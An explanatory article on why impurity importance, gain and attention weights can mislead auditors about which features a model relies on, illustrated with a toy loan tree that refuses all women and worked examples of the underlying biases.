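# When built-in importance measures mislead auditors about what a model relies on

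## What built-in importance measures compute and what an auditor needs to know

Built-in importance measures are scores that rank a machine-learning model's inputs and that training or running the model produces with almost no extra computation. An auditor who must say whether a bank's loan model uses applicants' sex may have only the importance chart from the modelling software, which lists the model's features (its inputs, such as income, age or sex) with a bar beside each. If the bar for sex is short, the auditor needs to know what the software added up to draw it before deciding whether to sign a statement that the model does not use sex. That calculation differs between kinds of model and even between software packages. For models built from decision trees, the bar often shows impurity importance. Neural networks that process text or medical records often come with attention weights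 instead, which a program can display as colours over the words of a document.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts cases through a branching series of questions. A question such as "Is income below 30,000?" splits applicants into two groups, and later questions split those groups again. Each final group, or leaf, has one prediction for everyone in it, normally the majority outcome among the past cases there. To grow a tree, software starts with all the training cases in one group, tries the available questions, and keeps the one that leaves the two new groups least mixed in outcome. It then repeats the search inside each group. The software chooses each question without considering later ones because finding the smallest tree that fits the data is computationally intractable in general, as *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains.

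A single tree is unstable, because changing a few training cases can produce a very different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by combining the votes of many trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and each split is chosen from only a few randomly selected features. Roughly a third of the cases are left out of any given tree's sample, so they can serve as a small test set for that tree. The free Python library scikit-learn builds 100 trees by default, each grown to full depth without pruning, according to its reference page *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*.

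Boosting trains trees in sequence, each one to correct the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. The corresponding score for boosted trees is gain, the total reduction in training loss that the software credits to a feature's splits.

### Impurity importance, computed by hand

Growing a tree requires a number for how mixed a group is. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is Gini impurity:

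G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the group with outcome k. A group in which everyone repaid has G = 0, and an evenly divided one has G = 0.5, the maximum for two outcomes. When a question divides group t into a left group L and a right group R, impurity falls by

Δ(t) = G(t) − a·G(L) − b·G(R)

where a and b are the fractions of the group that go left and right. Impurity importance, also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, adds up these reductions for each feature. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, write it in a form equivalent to

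Importance of feature j = (1/B) · Σ (over trees) Σ (over splits on j) w(t)·Δ(t)

with B the number of trees and w(t) the share of all training cases that reach group t. Software usually rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

In a made-up example of the arithmetic, a bank has records of 100 past loans, half of which were repaid. The software first splits the borrowers by income, then splits the higher-income group by sex, and stops.

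| Group | Repaid | Defaulted | Gini impurity | What the tree does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 50 | 0.500 | splits on income |
| Income below 30,000 | 5 | 45 | 0.180 | refuses |
| Income 30,000 or more | 45 | 5 | 0.180 | splits on sex |
| Income 30,000 or more, men | 42 | 0 | 0.000 | approves |
| Income 30,000 or more, women | 3 | 5 | 0.469 | refuses |

The income split lowers impurity by 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.32. Every case passes through it, so it contributes the full 0.32. The sex split lowers impurity by 0.18 − (42/50) × 0 − (8/50) × 0.469 = 0.105, but only half the cases reach it, so it contributes 0.0525. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the importances are 86% for income and 14% for sex.

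This tree approves no women. The chart shows a long bar for income and a short bar for sex, but it doesn't show whether the short bar reflects a mild adjustment or a rule that excludes half the population. The arithmetic is correct. It measures how much each feature helped to sort the training cases, and few cases were left to sort by sex after the tree had split on income.

The thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that lower impurity on the training sample does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on new data.

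The chart may not show impurity. LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, counts how many times the model uses each feature by default and offers gain as an option. The plotting function in XGBoost, another such library, also defaults to a count, called "weight". The toy tree splits once on income and once on sex, so a chart of counts would show two equal bars. An auditor cannot tell which measure a chart shows if its unit is not labeled.

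### Attention weights

An attention layer solves a different problem, that of combining many pieces of input into one summary. The network first turns each word of a text (or each entry in a patient's record) into a vector of numbers. The layer then compares a query vector, for example one that represents a question about the text, with a key vector for each position t, and obtains a score sₜ. In the scaled dot-product form, which Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, credit to Vaswani and colleagues (2017), the score is

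sₜ = q·kₜ / √d

where q is the query, kₜ the key and d the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

Three words with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each position's vector by its weight and adds up the results, and later parts of the network compute the prediction from that sum. So an attention weight is a mixing proportion inside the network. It belongs to a position in one input, and the network recomputes it for each new text. Large language models stack many of these layers, each with several sets of weights, so a word has no single attention weight unless somebody chooses a layer or averages over them.

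Treating a mixing proportion as a measure of importance is an interpretation. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the view then common among language researchers: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They illustrate this view with a heat map of the weights over a hostile film review. The word "waste" stands out, and a reader will naturally conclude that it produced the negative verdict. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind that conclusion.

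### Cheap and on by default

Much of the popularity of these scores comes from their convenience. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, call the forest's scores a "low-cost by-product of the learning step", since the software already computes every impurity reduction to choose the splits. Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the network computes them whenever it makes a prediction.

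Impurity scores are much faster to compute than permutation scores. In scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees*, which uses 1,000 artificial cases with ten features, computing the impurity scores took 0.006 seconds. Shuffling each feature ten times and measuring how much the model's performance dropped took 0.486 seconds, about eighty times as long. The delay is small here, but the ratio matters more for large models and data sets with many features. Somebody also has to decide to run the slower method, whereas Zhou and Hooker note that impurity importance is the default for almost every tree-based model in Python. The scikit-learn page includes a warning that impurity scores can mislead for features with many distinct values, but a chart pasted into an audit file is unlikely to include it. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues,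 2007) had demonstrated this bias by simulation.

### Reliance and relevance

"Sex matters in this model" can be a statement about the model or about the world. A trained model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the other inputs held fixed, changes its output. A feature is *relevant* if it helps predict the outcome in the population, whether or not a given model uses it.

Reliance and relevance can both be defined exactly. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the absence of reliance using all pairs of inputs that differ only in feature j. If the largest difference in the model's output within any pair is zero, the model does not depend on the feature anywhere. This definition uses no outcome data. For relevance, Sutera and colleagues use the standard definition from research on feature selection, by which a feature is relevant if it carries information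 about the outcome once some set of the other features, possibly empty, is known. The definition has to include the other features because some features are informative only in combination. For example, if the outcome is "yes" exactly when two fair coins land differently, both coins are relevant because together they predict the outcome perfectly, even though neither predicts anything alone.

Reliance without relevance occurs when a model overfits, meaning it memorises accidents of its training data. A clear example is scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, which adds two columns of random values to the Titanic passenger list and trains a forest to predict who survived. One column has a different number for nearly every passenger, and the other has only three categories. The forest was right on 100% of its training cases and 81.4% of new ones. Impurity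 importance ranked the column of random numbers among the most important features. Permutation importance, computed by shuffling each column in turn on held-out passengers, ranked sex and ticket class highest and put both random columns close to zero.

Whether the impurity score or the shuffling result was right depends on the question. When the developers shuffled the same columns on the training passengers, accuracy fell noticeably more than it had on new passengers, because the forest had based its answers partly on random numbers. An analyst who wants to know what predicts survival should ignore the random-number column. An auditor who has to say what this forest uses should include it, and would have wrongly ruled it out by relying on the near-zero result on new passengers. When each leaf had to hold at least 20 passengers, the forest could no longer memorise the training data. Its accuracy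 was 81.0% in training and 83.2% on new cases, and the importance of the noise columns dropped.

The two notions also differ when features duplicate each other. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two identical columns and a model that outputs their average. Once the first column is known, the second adds no information about the outcome. Yet the model relies on both, since changing one column from 0 to 2 while the other stays at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Another, equally accurate model could use only the first column. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that many models may fit the same data about equally well while depending on different features. A study of which features predict default in the population therefore cannot establish which features one bank's model relies on.

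Impurity importance falls between reliance and relevance. It comes from a particular trained model, which suggests reliance, but it measures how well a feature sorts outcomes, which suggests relevance. Raskutti and colleagues list fourteen methods of feature analysis with the notion of irrelevance each one targets, and for impurity importance they list that notion as "Unclear".

### The ranking and the single decision

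An importance chart gives one number per feature for the whole model, but a refused applicant, or a regulator acting for one, asks about a single decision. In the toy tree, the effect of recorded sex depends on the applicant. Changing it for someone who earns 20,000 doesn't affect the decision, but changing it for a woman who earns 40,000 turns a refusal into an approval.

Sutera and colleagues show that the forest's global score is an average of local ones. They follow each training case through a tree and record how much impurity falls or rises at each split on the feature. On the toy tree, the sex split moves each of the 42 better-off men from a group with impurity 0.18 into one with impurity 0, a local score of +0.18. It moves each of the 8 better-off women into a more mixed group, a local score of −0.289. The 50 low earners never reach the split and score 0. The average over all 100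 is 0.0525, matching the hand calculation. So the women whom the tree refused because of their sex lower the global score for sex. A negative local score has a sensible meaning, that the split increased uncertainty about that person's outcome, but it is a poor guide to whether the feature decided the case.

Attention weights describe one input at a time, so a global ranking of words or record entries requires averaging them over many inputs.

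### Measures used for comparison

The most direct way to test a built-in score is to compare it with the results of an intervention, which changes or removes an input or internal component and records the change in output. Researchers do this to judge faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model uses, rather than how sensible it looks to people. Four measures recur in this literature.

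*Permutation importance* is the drop in a model's accuracy when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases without changing the model. Fisher and colleagues express it as the expected loss with the feature shuffled divided by the expected loss without shuffling. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

A *gradient* is the rate at which the model's output for one case changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradients suit neural networks, whose outputs vary smoothly, better than trees, whose outputs change in steps. A feature's gradient can be zero for one case even though the model depends on that feature in other cases.

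*Leave-one-out removal* refers to two ways of removing a feature and comparing results. Jain and Wallace delete a word from a trained model's input and measure how much the output changes, which is evidence of how much the model relies on that word. Others retrain the model without the feature and compare accuracy, which helps show whether the feature was needed.

*Shapley values*, which many analysts compute with a method called SHAP, come from cooperative game theory. Each feature is a player, and its value is its average contribution over all the subsets of other features it could join. Raskutti and colleagues stress that the meaning of a value depends on the game's payoff, which can be a prediction, a loss or the result of an intervention. They also stress that positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a feature with a value of zero may still have influence.

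None of the four is a perfect measure. According to the documentation for the R package *xplainfi* (2026), measures based on loss quantify predictive importance under a particular kind of intervention, and shuffling, refitting and resampling are different interventions. The toy tree, for example, classifies 92 of the 100 training cases correctly with the sex question and 90 without it. The question's importance measured by accuracy is therefore two percentage points, although deleting it would turn eight refusals into approvals.

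### What the auditor has to rule out

Most of an auditor's work concerns two kinds of feature, prohibited attributes and deceptive cues. A prohibited attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision may not be based on. Much of the demand for audits comes from legal duties to avoid such decisions. A deceptive cue is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. A standard example is a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If one hospital sends sicker patients, a network can learn to predict disease from the tag instead of the lung. To study such failures under controlled conditions, researchers sometimes plant a cue in the training data so that they know the model relies on it, then check whether an importance score reveals it.

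A bank can delete the column for a prohibited attribute such as sex, and the chart will then have no bar for it, but other columns may carry the same information. A permitted feature that does so is called a proxy. Fisher and colleagues point out that models that predict reoffending might use race or sex directly, or use proxies for them. US courts increasingly use such models, and their makers often keep them secret. The auditor therefore has to decide which claim to check before choosing a test. "The output does not change when we change the entry for sex" concerns reliance on one column. "Men and women receive approvals at the same rate" is a condition that Raskutti and colleagues, like the fairness literature generally, call demographic parity. Because of a proxy, a model can meet the first condition and fail the second.

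If the score puts a harmless feature near the top, the auditor will naturally investigate, and a direct test will take some time but usually correct the mistake. A false clearance, a finding that a model does not rely on a feature when it does, tends instead to end the inquiry. The bank then uses the certified model, and the applicants it harms see neither the model nor the chart, so the error may last as long as the model stays in service.

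This mistake is especially likely with built-in scores because they are rarely exactly zero. Softmax makes every attention weight positive. According to scikit-learn's timing example, impurity importance is less likely than permutation importance to omit a feature entirely, and the Titanic forest gave positive scores to pure noise. An auditor who wants to rule out reliance on a feature must therefore choose a threshold, because neither formula supplies one. In the toy tree, a feature with a score of 14% was enough to refuse every woman who applied.

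## Theory: why the scores can differ from what the model uses

An auditor could safely clear any feature that scores below a threshold if useless features scored near zero and a feature's score rose whenever the model relied on it more. Impurity importance meets neither condition, and attention weights have comparable faults. These faults follow from the formulas, so an auditor can identify them before examining any particular model.

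### Many chances to split well

When a tree searches for the best split, some features get more chances than others. A feature with two categories, such as recorded sex, can be split only one way. A feature with four unordered categories, such as region, can be split seven ways: four that separate one region from the other three, and three that divide the regions into pairs. In general, k unordered categories can be split in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, or 524,287 for twenty categories. Software that stores categories as ordered numbers tries only k − 1 splits. A continuous feature, such as income to the penny, has n − 1 possible cutpoints in a group of n cases.

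Strobl and colleagues compare this search to running many statistical tests on the same data. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the outcome, and any single division of it has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. If the feature has two categories, it can be divided in only one way, but four categories allow seven divisions. If these seven were independent, the probability that at least one looked good would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The divisions overlap, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The score includes the winning division's impurity reduction, with no correction for the number of divisions tried.

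Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that if data mix continuous and categorical features and every feature is useless, the probability that the first split falls on a continuous one approaches 1 as the number of cases grows. In trees of limited depth whose internal groups each keep a fixed fraction of the cases, the categorical features' share of total importance shrinks to zero. This happens because the number of cutpoints on a continuous feature keeps growing with the data, while the number of ways to divide a fixed set of categories does not. These results hold only in the limit. In a group of 120 cases, a continuous feature has only 119 cutpoints, so an unordered feature with twenty categories may well beat it.

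### What a useless feature earns

Strobl (2005), in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*, calculated how large the lucky reductions are. The calculation starts from the fact that small groups look purer than they are. A group of one case always has an impurity of zero, whatever population it came from. For a group of N cases, the impurity computed from the sample averages G(N − 1)/N, where G is the true value. Splitting n cases on a useless feature leaves the true impurity unchanged but produces two smaller groups, each with a larger underestimate. Putting these averages into the formula for Δ gives an expected reduction of

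G − G/n − a(G − G/n_L) − b(G − G/n_R) = G/n

wherever the division falls, because a = n_L/n and b = n_R/n. If the software creates one branch for every category, each branch beyond the second adds another G/n.

The chi-squared statistic (χ²), the standard measure of association in a table of counts, leads to the same numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome, the impurity reduction in a group of n cases equals the group's impurity times χ²/n. In a group of 120 borrowers, half of whom repaid, that is 0.5 × χ²/120. A useless feature with k categories has a χ² of about k − 1 on average. Splitting on a useless two-category feature therefore reduces impurity by about 0.5 × 1/120 = 0.004, and a twenty-way split on a useless twenty-category feature reduces it by about 0.5 × 19/120 = 0.08. *On Biases in Estimating Multi-Valued Attributes* (Kononenko, 1995) similarly reports that the Gini index and several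 related measures tend to rise linearly with a feature's number of values.

Most forest software makes only two-way splits, so the relevant number for the twenty-category feature lies between 0.004 and 0.08. It cannot exceed 0.08, because merging categories never makes the groups purer, and it is usually well above 0.004, because the software picks the best of many groupings. With six borrowers in each category, a rough calculation puts it near 0.05. A lucky split on a meaningless code at the top of a tree can therefore score about as much as the split that refused every woman in the toy tree of the loan example, which scored 0.0525.

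Missing values have a similar effect. Some software judges each feature only on the cases that have a value for it, so the expected reduction is G divided by that smaller number. If half of the applicants left a field blank, its expected reduction by chance is twice that of a complete field. The field also has fewer cutpoints, which should make trees less likely to choose it, but Strobl's review of earlier simulations found that trees preferred features with more missing values, so the smaller sample mattered more. Strobl, Boulesteix and Augustin (2007) later gave this finding formal support in *Unbiased split selection for classification trees based on the Gini Index* by deriving the exact distribution of the best cutpoint's reduction for a continuous feature.

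The resampling in random forests distorts the scores further, because some borrowers appear two or three times in a tree's sample, which exaggerates any chance pattern. Strobl and colleagues ran chi-squared tests on 1,000 simulated data sets with useless features. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. After resampling with replacement, they shifted towards zero, most of all for features with many categories. The average χ² roughly doubles because the new sample keeps the chance patterns of the old one and adds more.

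### Grading the tree on its own training cases

These lucky reductions enter the score because the software measures each split on the same cases it used to choose the split. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, make this explicit by rewriting impurity importance as a covariance. As a training case moves down a tree, its predicted value changes at each split. Adding up the changes at the splits on one feature gives that case's total for the feature. The feature's importance is the covariance between these totals and the actual outcomes, both taken from the training data.

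In the toy tree, the predicted repayment rate for better-off applicants is 0.90 before the sex split. The split raises it by 0.10 for the 42 men, all of whom repaid, and lowers it by 0.525 for the 8 women, of whom 3 repaid. With repayment coded as 1 and default as 0, the covariance over all 100 cases is (42 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.525)/100 = 0.02625. This is exactly half of the 0.0525 computed earlier, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is half its Gini impurity. The two new predicted rates, 1.00 and 0.375, came from these same 50 people, so the covariance would have been just as large if the women's low rate had been an accident of the sample. Several corrected scores use cases that the tree has not seen.

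Errors of this kind cannot cancel out over many splits, because a split never increases the weighted average impurity of the training cases. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, and adding splits to a tree never lowers a feature's score.

### Why deep trees are worse

A group far down a tree holds few cases, so a useless split there produces a large reduction in impurity, about G/n_t for a group of n_t cases. The score multiplies this reduction by the group's weight, n_t/n, which cancels the effect of group size, so a useless split adds about G/n to the score at any depth. The total therefore depends on the number of such splits, and a tree that separates n cases completely needs n − 1 of them. If all the features are useless, their expected contributions add up to G(n − 1)/n, which is the entire impurity at the top of the tree, and the chart would show bars summing to 100%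 for features that predict nothing.

Li and colleagues proved a bound that covers the more realistic situation in which some features do carry information. Let m be the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf, d the greatest depth, n the number of cases and p the number of features. The expected total importance of the useless features, even in the worst tree that fits these limits, is at most

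C · d · log(np) / m

for some constant C. The proof counts the distinct groups of cases that such a tree could form, at most (np)^d, and limits the chance that any of them offers a large accidental reduction. For features with a bounded number of categories, log(np) improves to log p, which again favours continuous features over categorical ones. The bound assumes that useless features are independent of each other and of the informative ones, and that each tree's cases are drawn without replacement. Real data often violate the first assumption and standard forests the second.

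This bound depends mostly on the leaf size. With 10,000 cases and balanced trees, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 halves the depth and divides the bound by 200. Li and colleagues suggest that the bias should be very small once leaves hold more than about √n cases. The default forest in scikit-learn grows its trees to full depth, so auditors will often examine forests with small leaves, for which the bound is high.

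*Understanding Random Forests* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route and disputes the standard explanation along the way. The thesis measures impurity by entropy, in bits, so that an evenly divided yes-or-no outcome has an impurity of 1. For a useless feature with k values and an outcome with c values, a group of N cases yields an expected reduction of

(k − 1)(c − 1) / (2N · ln 2)

The error grows with the number of values a feature has and shrinks with the number of cases in the group. For a feature with four values and a yes-or-no outcome, it is 0.018 bits at 120 cases and 0.18 bits at 12. According to the thesis, this misestimation is the primary cause of the bias, and the search for the best cutpoint only makes it worse. Its evidence is that many-valued features also scored too high in forests that picked features and cutpoints at random.

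Strobl had concluded the opposite for two-way splits on categorical features, attributing the bias entirely to the search. The two accounts are compatible because they explain different quantities. Strobl's concerns which feature wins a single split, where a division chosen in advance gives the same G/n on any complete feature. The thesis's concerns the total score. A tree can split on a many-valued feature repeatedly, and a chain of two-way splits on it ends in the same small groups as one multiway split, with the same inflated reduction. In real trees, as the thesis concedes, splits on other features interrupt the chain. A standard forest has both the search bias and the inflation from small groups. Stopping the trees early removes most of the unreliable splits in small groups, but the search still biases the choice of feature in the splits that remain.

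A feature with more values can score lower than one with fewer, even when each completely determines the outcome. In a three-case example from the thesis, one feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the other records only whether the first is above 0, which is also the outcome. If the software chooses features and cutpoints at random, it sometimes cuts the three-valued feature in the wrong place and then uses the two-valued feature to finish separating the outcomes. As a result, the two-valued feature scores 0.54 bits and the three-valued one 0.38.

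### How noise elsewhere shrinks the bar for sex

An inflated score is less of a problem for an auditor than its effect on the other scores. Suppose the software had kept growing the toy tree, splitting on application number until every leaf was pure. Application number would get credit for all the remaining impurity, 0.1275, and the total would rise to 0.5. The shares would then be 64% for income, 25.5% for application number and 10.5% for sex, down from 14%, even though the split on sex had not changed. The tree would still approve every better-off man without checking his application number, while approval for better-off women would now depend on theirs.

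Li and Melikechi derived a general version of this result. In their model, the outcome is the sum of an effect of a continuous feature X, an effect of a two-category feature Z, and random noise with variance σ², all independent. Provided that Z offers the best first split, the tree uses it at the top and cannot use it again, because everyone in each resulting group has the same value. All later splits have to use X. In a fully grown tree with many cases, the scores approach

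Importance of Z → variance due to Z
Importance of X → variance due to X + σ²

so the continuous feature receives all the credit for fitting the noise. If the two effects and the noise each have variance 1, X gets two thirds of the total and Z one third, although they matter equally. If the noise variance is 8, as it might be for an outcome that is hard to predict, Z gets a tenth. The difference in outcome between the two categories is the same in both cases. Sex is usually a two-category column among many continuous ones, so this bias works towards a false clearance.

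Small groups are at a further disadvantage. For a yes-or-no outcome, the impurity reduction from a two-way split can be written as

Δ = 2ab(p_L − p_R)²

where p_L and p_R are the outcome rates on the two sides. In the toy tree this gives 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.625² = 0.105 for the sex split, as before. The product ab is largest when the sides are equal. A 60-point gap in repayment rates earns 0.18 if the groups are the same size, but only 0.034 if one group is 5% of applicants. A model could treat every member of a small ethnic minority harshly and still show a short bar for ethnicity. A related imbalance affects useless features: Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe impurity scores as biased towards genetic variants whose rarer form is relatively common.

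### Gain can fall when reliance rises

The faults described so far mostly involve chance, and more data or shallower trees would reduce them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes one that remains even when the tree fits the data perfectly. The paper calls a measure inconsistent if changing a model so that it relies more on a feature can lower that feature's score. It uses two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough to show that gain is inconsistent. Model A gives a high risk only to patients with both symptoms. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10 points.

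| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Output with fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| Average effect of adding a cough | 40 | 50 |
| Average effect of adding a fever | 40 | 40 |
| First split | fever | cough |
| Gain credited to cough | 800 | 625 |
| Gain credited to fever | 400 | 800 |

The gains are calculated from assumptions that Lundberg and Lee (2017) state in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the work. Each of the four leaves holds the same number of patients, and the loss is the squared error. In Model A the total variance is 1,200. The fever split removes 400 of it, and the cough split, which separates 0 from 80 among patients with fever, removes the other 800. In Model B cough is the more informative feature, so it moves to the top of the tree,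 where it removes 625 of the total variance of 1,425. Fever removes the other 800 by separating 10 from 90. Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, and more than fever does, yet its gain falls from 800 to 625 and ranks below fever's.

The misranking comes from the order of the splits. When two features have a combined effect, the gain from that effect is credited to the feature in the lower split. Making a feature more influential can move it to the top split, where it no longer gets that credit. If Model B split on fever first, the gain would be 1,025 for cough and 400 for fever. Averaging over the two orders gives 825 for cough and 600 for fever, which ranks them correctly. Shapley values also average over all orders, and Lundberg and colleagues prove that their version, applied to a model's output, is consistent. A random forest does some of this averaging because it considers only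 a few features at each split, but whenever both features are available, it splits on the more informative one first.

The two coins mentioned earlier, where the outcome is "yes" exactly when they land differently, are an extreme case. The first coin the tree splits on removes no impurity, because the outcome is still evenly divided on both sides, and the second coin removes all of it. A single tree would therefore give one coin a score of 0% and the other 100%, although flipping either one always changes the output. In a forest, each coin would come first about half the time, so the scores would even out. They would even out less reliably in a boosted model with a few trees.

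A consistent measure can still have the other errors. Li and colleagues point out that SHAP values also favour useless features more as trees grow deeper, because they describe a model that has fitted noise. This is an error only if an auditor wants to know which features are relevant to the outcome.

### From attention weight to contribution

Attention weights come from a different calculation and fail for different reasons. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, analyse a network simple enough to write out in full. It has one attention layer and classifies a review as positive if its output is above zero. Each word's vector goes through a learned transformation to produce a value vector vₜ. The layer averages the value vectors using the attention weights αₜ, and a final set of coefficients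 w turns the average into a number. For a single set of attention weights, the output is

f = w·(Σₜ αₜvₜ) = Σₜ αₜ(w·vₜ)

so each position contributes its weight times w·vₜ. A heat map shows αₜ and leaves out the second factor.

That factor can reverse the ranking. If one word has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, both vectors point in the same direction as w, and w has length 1, then the words contribute 0.09 and 0.5. The first word gets 90% of the colour in the heat map but supplies only 15% of the output. A long value vector at right angles to w contributes nothing, whatever its weight, and one that points away from w lowers the output. Attention weights cannot show that a word lowers the output, because they are always positive.

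Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the disagreement by giving a sentiment classifier the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". They compared two summaries of the attention weights with five results from post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training. Both attention summaries ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the post hoc results did. All seven marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only two of the post hoc results showed that it counted against a positive classification.

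Their first theorem compares a word's attention weight with the gradient for its vector. For one set of weights the gradient is

αₜ · [W_vᵀw + (1/√d) · w·(vₜ − v̄) · W_kᵀq]

where v̄ is the weighted average of the value vectors, and W_v and W_k are the transformations that produce values and keys. The first term in brackets is the effect of changing the word's content while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of the change on the weights themselves, which is large if the word's value vector differs a lot from the average. Both are multiplied by αₜ, so in this network the gradient and the attention weight will tend to be correlated. The brackets can still differ greatly between words, and in sign.

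The second theorem covers LIME, a post hoc method that deletes random sets of words, replaces them with a placeholder, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. In long documents with no repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to

w·(αₜvₜ − αₜ′vₜ′)

where the primes mark the weight and value vector of the placeholder. On a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, the formula's predictions were close to LIME's actual scores even though some words repeated. LIME therefore measures a difference between the word and what replaces it, and an attention weight includes no such comparison.

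An attention weight applies only to the word that is present, and a replacement may get a much larger weight, whereas reliance concerns what happens when somebody changes the input. In a made-up example, a text consists of a pronoun and one other word. With "she", the scores before softmax are 0 for the pronoun and 3 for the other word, which gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95. With "he", the pronoun's score is also 3, so the weights are equal. If the pronoun's value is −1 and the other word's is +1, the output is 0.91 with "she" and 0 with "he". An auditor who looked only at the first text would see a weight of 5% on the pronoun and might conclude that the model doesn't rely on it. The gradient formula has the same limitation, since it describes tiny changes and replacing "she" with "he" is not a tiny change.

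### Layers, heads and sinks

Each attention layer has components called heads, and each head produces its own set of attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues consider the two usual ways of combining heads into one map, the average and the maximum, and note that they can produce very different explanations. If one word has weights of 0.6 and 0 in two heads and another has 0.35 in both, the first ranks higher by the maximum and the second by the average. The heads also have different value vectors, so a word's contributions in two heads may cancel or reinforce each other, and neither method accounts for this.

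Stacking layers creates a more serious problem, because after the first layer a position no longer represents only its own word. Suppose that in the first layer the position of "applicant" takes 80% of its content from "she", while the position of "she" keeps all of its own content. In the second layer, the position that produces the decision puts a weight of 0.9 on "applicant" and 0.1 on "she". A heat map of the second layer would show 10% for the pronoun, but its share traced back to the input is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 82%.

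Multiplying the weights through the layers in this way is called attention rollout. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how these networks fail, reports that rollout correlates better with model predictions than raw weights do. However, rollout still treats each weight as a proportion of content and does not account for the value vectors. According to the review, rollout's maps for image models are noisy because the method leaves out nonlinear steps and the residual path's contribution.

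The residual path, or skip connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so a position's new vector is its old vector plus whatever the attention layer adds. If the old vector has length 10 and the addition has length 1, the attention weights describe a small part of what moves on to the next layer. A word can therefore keep its influence at its own position even if no attention weight points to it. For example, when a language model predicts from the last position in a text, the last word's content reaches the prediction along this path.

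Some positions, called attention sinks, receive high attention weights but carry little content. In language models they are often the first token or a separator. Sinks are useful because softmax makes the weights in each head sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing the head responds to. A network can learn to put the unneeded weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing. For example, if the start marker has a score of 4 and each of three words has a score of −3, the marker receives 99.7% of the weight.

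Sinks make any fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose the marker has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.01, while a pronoun has a weight of 0.03 and a value vector of length 10. The pronoun's weighted vector is about thirty times as long as the marker's (0.3 against 0.0095), yet an auditor who ignores weights below 0.05 would never examine the pronoun. Removing the marker from the display and rescaling the other weights helps in this case, but it also makes a head that was effectively switched off appear to attend strongly to the words.

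### Different weights with the same output

A layer's output does not determine the weights that produced it. Suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) all produce an output of 2, even though the middle position gets no weight in the first set and all of it in the second. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable.

The same thing happens whenever a text has sufficiently more positions than the value vectors have dimensions. A change uₜ to the weights has no effect on the output if Σuₜvₜ = 0, and the weights still sum to 1 if Σuₜ = 0. With 500 words and value vectors of 64 dimensions, the weights can move in at least 435 independent directions without changing the output, as long as no weight becomes negative. Lopardo and colleagues describe how Brunner and colleagues (2020) used this property to separate attention weights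 into an "effective" part and a remainder.

Even when the weights are non-identifiable, they affect how the layer responds to changes. The three sets of weights give the same output for this text, but if the middle value changes from 2 to 5 and the weights stay fixed, the outputs become 2, 5 and 3. However, very different weights can produce the same predictions on the texts an auditor has examined, and the auditor can learn little from one network's map about another network that performs equally well. Researchers also disagree about which alternative weights count, because a network computes its weights from the words and may be unable to produce an arbitrary set that somebody writes in by hand. Experiments on trained networks have tested both weights set by hand and weights that a network computes.

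Training can also lead to different solutions. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues of networks that learn to recognise correctly nested brackets. A single layer's attention pattern could be almost random while accuracy remained high. In the same year, Cui and colleagues studied a counting task in which attention hardly depended on the words in one solution and varied with their meaning in another. Other parts of a network can evidently perform computation that a reader of the heat map would attribute to attention.

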